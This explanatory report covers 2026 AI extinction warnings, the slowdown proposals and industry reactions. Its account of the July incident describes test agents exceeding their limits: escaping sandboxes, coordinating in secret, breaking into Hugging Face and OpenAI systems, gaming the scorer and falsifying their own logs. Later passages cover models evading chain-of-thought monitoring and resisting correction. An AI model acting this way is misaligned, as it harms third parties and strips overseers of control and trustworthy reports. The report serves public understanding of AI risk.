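# Reactions in 2026 to warnings of human extinction from AI, the calls for a coordinated slowdown, and the claim that they are a bailout play

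## The warnings of 2026 and the events behind them

During 2026, researchers and chief executives at leading artificial intelligence companies said publicly that the technology they were building might kill everyone. Several of them asked for a coordinated slowdown, in which companies or countries hold back together under common rules. Many people believed them. Others accused the companies of trying to shut out rivals, form a cartel, escape financial trouble or advertise. The insiders made several different claims, and both reactions are hard to judge without knowing those claims and the events that year that prompted them.

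### The basic ideas

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. People in the field often estimate its probability and call the estimate p(doom), although Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that "doom" is a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe. Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time. The fear of extinction is mostly about AI beyond these models, called superintelligence, which would outperform the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

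Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because engineers do not write a model's goals directly. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimization step using a vast amount of computing power. This produces a system whose overall behavior nobody can fully describe.

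In recursive self-improvement, AI does a growing share of the work of building its more capable successors. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the worry that each generation might build the next faster than humans could on their own, while misalignment stays hidden until a system has more autonomy or ability. A flaw could then pass from one generation to the next before anyone noticed it.

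Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives two broad routes: humans could use powerful AI as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen, or they could lose control of it. The argument for loss of control is roughly that an agent pursuing almost any goal does better if nobody switches it off and if it has more money, computing power and access. An agent whose goals differ from what people intended therefore has a reason to resist correction, even if it bears nobody ill will. People can still correct a weak system, but they might fail to correct one that out-thinks them, and if its plans leave no room for humans, humans die. Skeptics dispute whether training produces agents with such goals, and whether intelligence alone would let them defeat everyone who tried to stop them.

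These warnings began before 2026. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The labs did not stop. Two months later the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

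### January: "The Adolescence of Technology"

On January 26, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay. It sorts the dangers of powerful AI into five groups: systems that develop goals of their own, small groups that use AI to make biological or cyber weapons, large actors that use it to build a totalitarian order, economic upheaval, and the side effects of very fast change. Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation by itself.

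Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* that Amodei had raised the same dangers for years, and that the essay mainly restated them in starker language and sometimes with shorter timelines. Kahn found the remedies more newsworthy, among them a progressive tax that might fall on AI companies' outsize profits. Amodei was not yet campaigning for a slowdown. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he attributed his later change of mind to the speed-up from recursive self-improvement, which he dated to roughly the summer, and to what happened at OpenAI in July.

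### July: the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a set of tests called ExploitGym. In each test, an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer over many steps) has to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the tests and had put each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of what followed to an internal research model that the company never planned to release.

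Some of the tests were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tests, and 93% of the ones the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but their sandboxes shared a service for installing software. On July 8 an agent that was stuck left a request for help there, and others found it. The agents began using the service as a message board to share what they learned, including ways to reach the internet. On July 10 one of them found working login credentials exposed online for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A day later agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they soon had administrator-level access to several parts of its infrastructure. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. Agents then broke into OpenAI's own research computers,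 and OpenAI found them there after a security alert on July 19.

OpenAI could have caught this earlier. Agents had been leaving each other messages in the same service during training since May, and one internal team saw some of them late that month. When heavy agent traffic crashed the service in early July, the people who responded did not know the significance of what that team had seen. They rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs.

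Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a third from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board during the period under study, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

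Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to forge the flag for any task. But they concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they tried to fool the scorer. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, and in the cases it saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not human overseers. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted their forged flags at the start.

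Nobody was hurt, but the agents' behavior alarmed insiders. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack got going, over 90% quickly joined in. In their chains of thought, the running text in which a model works through a problem, they often described the attack as outside the assigned task, but they went ahead anyway. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own scores because the results would help the others. Amodei called the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective" and argued that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators used the same phrase in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that the attack might be the last warning we get.

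Several limits affect how much the investigation can prove. OpenAI set the period, agreed with the investigators on a list of seven questions, and could remove non-public information, though METR says the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and there was so much text that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Most importantly, they did not examine whether the agents in the incident would have done something far worse under other circumstances. An argument about extinction depends on that question, and the incident does not answer it. The incident does establish the more modest point that AI agents can get around their controls and attack a real company together when nobody has told them to.

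Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs had signed a letter asking the US government to help create the means to slow AI development.

### September: Coxon, Hubinger and their colleagues

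OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and three days later said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". On September 8, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, it announced that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

That same Tuesday, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote in a series of posts on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, by Fortune's count. Some skeptics alleged the whole thing was staged.

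Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He also wrote that many executives who choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press express fear in private. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, but not fake. In this account, researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon wrote of Anthropic that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", in a post quoted by the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). He thought a remedy might have to include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

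Coxon built models and was not an alignment researcher, so his posts are better evidence of what his colleagues believed than of whether they were right. His account of their beliefs was confirmed almost immediately.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves), wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years. Axios quotes him as saying that more senior employees are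 generally more concerned.

Current and former OpenAI staff gave related warnings. Two days before the resignation, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, described AI agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, and called a real loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". Paul Christiano, once OpenAI's head of alignment, wrote that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would probably mean permanently losing control of it, and that "most people could die" as a result.

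### Three claims and their evidence

The warnings contain at least three claims, and the evidence for them varies greatly in quality. News coverage tended to present these claims as one warning.

Hubinger's 10% probability of extinction is a personal estimate, because human extinction has no past cases to count. It rests on the general argument about losing control and on his judgment as someone who works on the problem every day. GDN Online reported that he did not spell out how AI might wipe people out, and that he called the risk from existing models "low". Such estimates can change a lot. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his own from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

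The circulating estimates also can't be meaningfully averaged, because they cover different outcomes and time periods. Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% refers to extinction. Amodei's 25%, which often appears beside it, is the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Hubinger's estimate has a ten-year limit, and many others have no time limit.

No outcome can show Hubinger to be wrong, because he already thought humanity would most likely still be here in 2036. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint and adds that there is no standard argument for a critic to answer. The complaint has merit, and a 10% figure deserves very little weight as a measurement. But the lack of data doesn't support a confident 0.1% either, and Axios notes that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane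 or a drug.

In his September essay, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but far short of extinction. He bases this forecast on a real event and assumes that progress continues at its recent rate. The window runs from about March to September 2027, so people will be able to partly assess the forecast afterward, though he predicted only that a swarm "could be capable" of this.

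Its weak point is the assumption that misalignment stays about the same as ability grows. Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests, and OpenAI has tightened its safeguards since then. Amodei's record on predictions is mixed. Early in 2025 he predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within months. Kahn found that this largely came true at Anthropic, but that AI wrote 20 to 40% of the code at most other businesses.

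The claim that no adequate alignment plan exists is the best supported of the three, because it describes the present and comes from the people whose job is to have the plan. Pachocki also gives technical reasons. One common method rewards a model during training for behavior that fits a set of written principles. It works well on average but can fail in situations training did not cover. In July, for example, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking into computers. Another method shapes a model's early training data so that it starts out with good habits, but hard training toward difficult goals can teach the model to reason its way around those habits.

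Developers then have to check whether the methods worked, which OpenAI has done mainly by reading models' chains of thought. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less dependable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any of it down. An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that models are becoming so good at telling when they might be being watched that tests will soon reveal almost nothing about how they would behave if left unconstrained.

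Still, researchers may find a plan in time, and the lack of one now doesn't establish how likely extinction is. Some specialists think existing methods will be enough. Transformer reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A person can accept everything Pachocki says about the state of the science and still put the probability of extinction well below Hubinger's 10%.

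### Later events

- **September 9:** Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee.
- **September 9:** Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.
- **September 12:** Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his plan for slowing the advance of AI capabilities.
- **September 13:** Amodei told CNN, in words that paddo quotes, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."
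- **Week of September 14:** Sanders was due to hold a briefing for senators on the dangers of AI, according to Axios.

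## What the slowdown proposals would require

Between June and November 2026, most of the insiders behind these warnings asked for measures short of stopping AI development: mandatory safety tests, tools that would make a slowdown possible later, limits on how fast models improve, and a waiting period before a powerful new model can help build its successor. An accusation that fits one of these requests may not fit another.

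### Pacing, pauses and bans

Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance while training continues, so that safety work can keep up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Leicht (2026) describes it as choosing to go faster when people are comfortable with security and slower when more acceleration would overwhelm institutions.

A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing more capable models. The 2023 open letter called for one, and the temporary ban on capability improvements that Coxon had in mind would be another. Some people still want a pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international deal. Leicht thinks a pause would be a blunder, because developers would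 later have to resume from a worse position.

A ban has no fixed end date. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed the call by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The bill that Senator Sanders promised in September would also ban superintelligence. A ban like this is narrower than a pause in one respect, because it could leave today's AI products unaffected.

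These categories overlap in practice. A pacing rule might forbid a company from training its next model until its safeguards catch up. For that company, the rule works as a pause, but it has a stated reason and ends when the company meets a condition.

### June: keeping a pause possible, and mandatory tests

In early June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published a post on keeping a pause possible. This is a smaller request than a pause, because a person can want the option without thinking anyone should use it yet. No company or government can safely agree to stop without a way to check that everyone else has stopped, and such a system takes time to build.

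In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also published in June, Amodei asked for binding safety tests. He had not done so earlier, he wrote, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic had therefore backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had changed the situation, because its hacking ability proved that AI models were now tools of "national strategic consequence".

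Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. If the tests pointed to an unacceptable risk of any of these kinds, the government could block the model. Amodei also calls for safeguards against political favoritism, strong security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and prompt reporting of serious incidents.

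Tests like these control products but don't limit the pace of development, so a company whose models kept passing could improve them as fast as it liked. Amodei accepted that tougher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, but he thought it was too early to design those measures.

Anthropic argued in its legislative framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. It also argued that states should stay free to regulate matters such as child safety.

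### July: the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later reached 1,386. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

The signers say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They argue that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, so society may need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. The signers therefore ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development.

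Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each gains by defecting whatever the others do. Appeals to conscience rarely solve such a problem, but a rule that binds everyone can, if people can see who is breaking it.

The signers do not ask anyone to slow down now. They propose no speed limit, trigger, law or deadline, and they do not mention extinction. They also do not say what the tools are, though these could plausibly include methods for checking how much computing power a developer uses to train models, and agreements about what happens when someone exceeds a limit. One comment published alongside the letter warns that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

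Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the regulatory climate might explain it. The US government was already holding back models case by case. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defends the letter's vagueness because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are or whether it is time to act. The signers' statements he collects support this. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that he did not know whether or when a deliberate slowdown would be necessary, only that failing to plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, in the near future. Nate Soares of the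 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longtime advocate of stopping, complained that phrases like "may need" understated a danger that could destroy civilization.

The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want to prepare for a slowdown, but not that they wanted one in July. In one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, signers made up only 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, though senior people signed at much higher rates.

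### September: a plan in three steps

Amodei had previously asked only for the option to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he called for an actual slowdown. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) points out that in January he had considered slowing down fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would press on if democracies held back. Faster recursive self-improvement over the summer and the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier lab, not only OpenAI, to act as if the attack had happened to it.

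Amodei also tried to answer an old objection to slowing down, that it is unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks there was no good answer when a pause was proposed in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying alignment with them was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models cheat, deceive and break into computers, which gives researchers something to study. He argues that if a slowdown gave alignment researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have longer to decide how society should use the technology.

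This is a good argument that a year of delay is worth more now than it was in 2023, but a year or two may not be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China. Even Amodei's shorter period is hard to fit into that lead. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei noted in November that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If only American labs gave up a year or two, and Chinese labs kept their pace, the lead would be gone. The plan therefore needs either chip restrictions that lengthen the lead or some agreement with China.

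Amodei's first step is for each frontier lab to give a team from an outside organization, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. The rest of the plan depends on these evaluators, because a company has little reason to respect a limit if it cannot tell whether its rivals do. An evaluator at OpenAI in May might have spotted the messages that agents were leaving one another, though OpenAI's own staff saw some of them and the tests still went ahead.

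Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Puel says it was the first time a lab had promised unilateral measures, but considers them modest.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The technology critic Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection is correct for a voluntary arrangement. METR can publish what it finds, but it cannot fine a company or stop a training run, and OpenAI set some of the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. Amodei partly concedes the point, since he also wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier lab.

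The next step, coordination among democracies, is the one that would require a slowdown. Frontier labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

Finally, Amodei proposes that the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China, "to the extent this is possible". He says they would need to take seriously the difficulty of verifying that the other side complies, and he wants to keep American export controls in place while the two countries talk. The steps need not happen strictly in order, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

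Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He insists that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. His three steps do not specify how much time is adequate. Leicht complained in mid-November that "no one knows" what pacing means in practice. He argued that this uncertainty allowed opponents to accuse supporters of wanting things they did not want, and supporters to promise benefits that would never arrive.

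### November: five principles for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published twelve days after Leicht's complaint, outlined a proposed US law and announced some voluntary delays at Anthropic. According to Parekh, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Amodei's first principle would require a company to complete a risk assessment whenever it starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, adds that independent evaluators or regulators would receive key information too sensitive to publish. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the July attack, so an assessment due only at release would have come too late or not at all.

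The testing principle is extended in the same way. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, among other threats to national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its commercial release, its use inside the company, or further training. In June, Amodei had asked only for power over deployment. He now also wants a well-defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Much depends on how "unacceptable" is defined, and Anthropic's own leaked draft bill had set a high bar for blocking a model.

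Every frontier lab would be legally required to have embedded evaluators. This partly answers Karpf's objection, though how well depends on what happens to a company that obstructs the evaluators.

The newest idea is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design better AI. Amodei suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. Parekh believes no other head of a frontier lab had proposed a government limit on recursive self-improvement, which the economics blog Noahpinion calls the biggest question in the pacing debate.

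If a lab finished a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would leave each model available for capabilities research for only about half the time before its successor arrived. Researchers would still have the previous model, so progress would slow without stopping. If self-improvement cut the interval to three months, a new model could hardly help with its immediate successor at all. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is gradual and becomes more restrictive as self-improvement speeds up, which is when people worried about losing control would most want it.

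The speed limit also has obvious weak points. Somebody has to decide what "significantly greater" means, and a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Enforcement would be intrusive. A regulator can easily see when a company releases a product, but checking which model an engineer used requires someone on site, which is one reason the speed limit depends on embedded evaluators.

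The last principle, pacing in the strict sense, is the most ambitious. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry. According to Parekh's summary, it would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that crossed them without matching gains in safety and security.

To make that comparison, regulators would need to measure both capability and alignment. Capability is easier to measure, and Amodei credits OpenAI with a new method based on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Nobody has an equally good measure of alignment, and Pachocki warned in September that OpenAI's main check, reading models' reasoning, was becoming less reliable. If regulators cannot tell whether safety has kept up with capability, they will risk blocking safe models or approving ones that only look safe.

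*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms from Amodei that bear on whether the law would favor the companies. Amodei wants a federal bill to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. A company that complied could still be sued for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Firms that wanted a law mainly to protect themselves would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Still, "primarily" and "most areas" leave room for exceptions, and these are principles, not the text of a bill.

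Amodei again rejected a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't be built safely.

That last promise is hard to assess because he names no finding that would change his mind. Hubinger had written in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. A person can believe that a problem is solvable without having solved it, so the two statements are compatible. But the policy they support depends on how confident one is that a solution will arrive in time. Lifland has little confidence that it will, and he wants to stop first, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He would resume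 only if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as possible.

### The proposals compared

Clark and Favaro's post is about preserving an option. The four later proposals compare as follows.

| | Amodei, June | *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Amodei, September | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is slowed | Deployment of individual models that fail safety tests | Nothing yet; the aim is to make pacing possible | Growth in capabilities at frontier labs | Risky releases, internal use and training; AI's role in building its successors; the industry's overall rate of progress |
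| Who decides | The US government | Open | Companies and democratic governments, then other governments too | The US government, under a federal law; states could go further in most areas |
| Who verifies | A government agency or authorized private testers | Open; new tools would make verification possible | Embedded evaluators; no settled method for authoritarian countries | Agencies or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators |
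| What triggers a restriction | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | No trigger | Alignment or safeguards that need more time | Unacceptable risk; a significantly more capable model; capability gains without matching safety gains |
| Who bears the cost | Developers above a computing threshold, and their customers | Governments and others that develop the tools | Frontier labs, and people who wait longer for AI's benefits | Companies at or near the frontier, and people who wait longer for AI's benefits |
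| Open-weight models | Same tests above the threshold | No mention | No separate rule in the three steps | Same rules if the developer is at or near the frontier |

How much a slowdown costs a company depends heavily on whether its rivals slow down too. A company that holds back alone loses customers to them. Under a common rule, all the companies may earn less than they would have with faster progress, but none falls behind the others. Amodei makes this point in September, when he promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That protection makes the plan more practical but also makes it look suspicious, since a cartel would want the same thing. However, nothing in the June tests, the letter's request, the three steps or the five principles would give the companies public money or guarantee their debts.

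The proposals would be difficult to apply to open-weight models. None of the four would ban them, and Anthropic says that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison. But in June Amodei wanted the government to be able to reverse a dangerous release. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so regulators would have to catch the danger before release. It might also be harder for an open-weight model to pass the tests, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot monitor how they use it.

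A US law would not reach a developer who trains and publishes a model in China. For such developers, Amodei relies on export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centers, better protection of American labs' secrets, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

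## How technology leaders, employees and commentators divided

The industry split publicly over open-weight models before it split over how fast to develop AI. On July 24, four days before the employees' letter appeared, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signers released a statement, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By mid-September, Huang was telling companies to run as fast as they could, while leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had sided with Amodei.

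### Two letters in July

The open-weights signers wanted US policymakers to avoid broad restrictions on models that anyone can download, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. Their case was partly economic. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they argued that American leadership depends more on a broad ecosystem than on any single frontier model, and that a business running its own copy of a model keeps control of its data and does not depend on one supplier. The signers also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted narrow legal remedies for its abuse.

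Their other argument was that open weights can improve safety. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model after releasing it and modified copies are hard to trace. But they said that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models that are just as good, and that if everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure can affect them all. This reasoning is strongest for hacking, where a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it for everybody. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update.

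A person can consistently sign both July letters if they want today's models to be downloadable and also want a way to slow the most advanced ones later, though The Next Web saw "opposite instincts" in the two. OpenAI supported both. It was missing from the first list of open-weights signers, but Xinhua counted it among 32 by the next day, and TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* noted that it had signed "quietly". The following week it endorsed the employees' letter.

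Some employees who signed that letter went well beyond its cautious wording. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that "the world is locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Axios reports that he compared such an explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He thought survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed too. On the day the letter came out, his boss, Mark Zuckerberg, told the New York Times that the discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zuckerberg also said that developing AI under tight control would amount to "abandoning our values". He did not name Anthropic or OpenAI, but ANI's *Zuckerberg Criticizes AI Rivals for Tight Control* (2026) described them as his targets.

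### The executives in September

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gradually came to accept pacing AI development. In a June memo quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, he and Pachocki proposed an international organization that could, among other things, coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed". Axios still called him a leading proponent of acceleration in July, when he said that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He told a podcast afterward that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities. Asked whether he would discuss deceleration with the White House, he accepted the need for pacing but said, "I wouldn't use the word deceleration".

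On September 12, within hours of Amodei's essay, he replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access, in a post that the blogger Manton Reece (2026) reproduced that day.

Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Elon Musk of xAI also backed Amodei, posting "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward"; he already wanted a body to review models before launch. Unlike Altman's endorsement, neither of these short statements commits a company to anything in particular. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) adds that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff in a memo that companies must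 take time to make AI safe, and endorsed broader outside testing.

On September 15, Amodei, Altman and Huang appeared at Dreamforce, a conference run by the business software company Salesforce. Altman told the audience that the public was right to fear both losing control of AI and a few powerful companies imposing their views on the world. But his case differed from Amodei's. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, in *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), he called it dangerous for a company to say it will slow down only if its rivals do, and said each company has to make its systems safe whatever the others are doing.

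Huang opposed an industry-wide slowdown. "We don't need any new laws," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He regards safety as an engineering problem and thinks a company that doubts its system should fix it before releasing it, while everyone else carries on. Huxiu reports that he considered market pressure and existing product liability law enough to punish makers of defective products. Days later, he repeated his advice to go "as fast as we can" in an interview covered by CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*.

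In the same interview Huang put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at 0%. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts this with some of his other remarks, including that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. When President Trump phoned him on stage and called the fear of AI a hoax, Huang did not adopt the word, and said only that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science. That statement is defensible, but 0% is a much stronger claim, which a lack of good evidence for a catastrophe cannot establish. Huang's figure also covers only the period Coxon wrote about, to the end of the decade, while Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036.

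Huang's approach of holding back a product until it is ready would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during testing.

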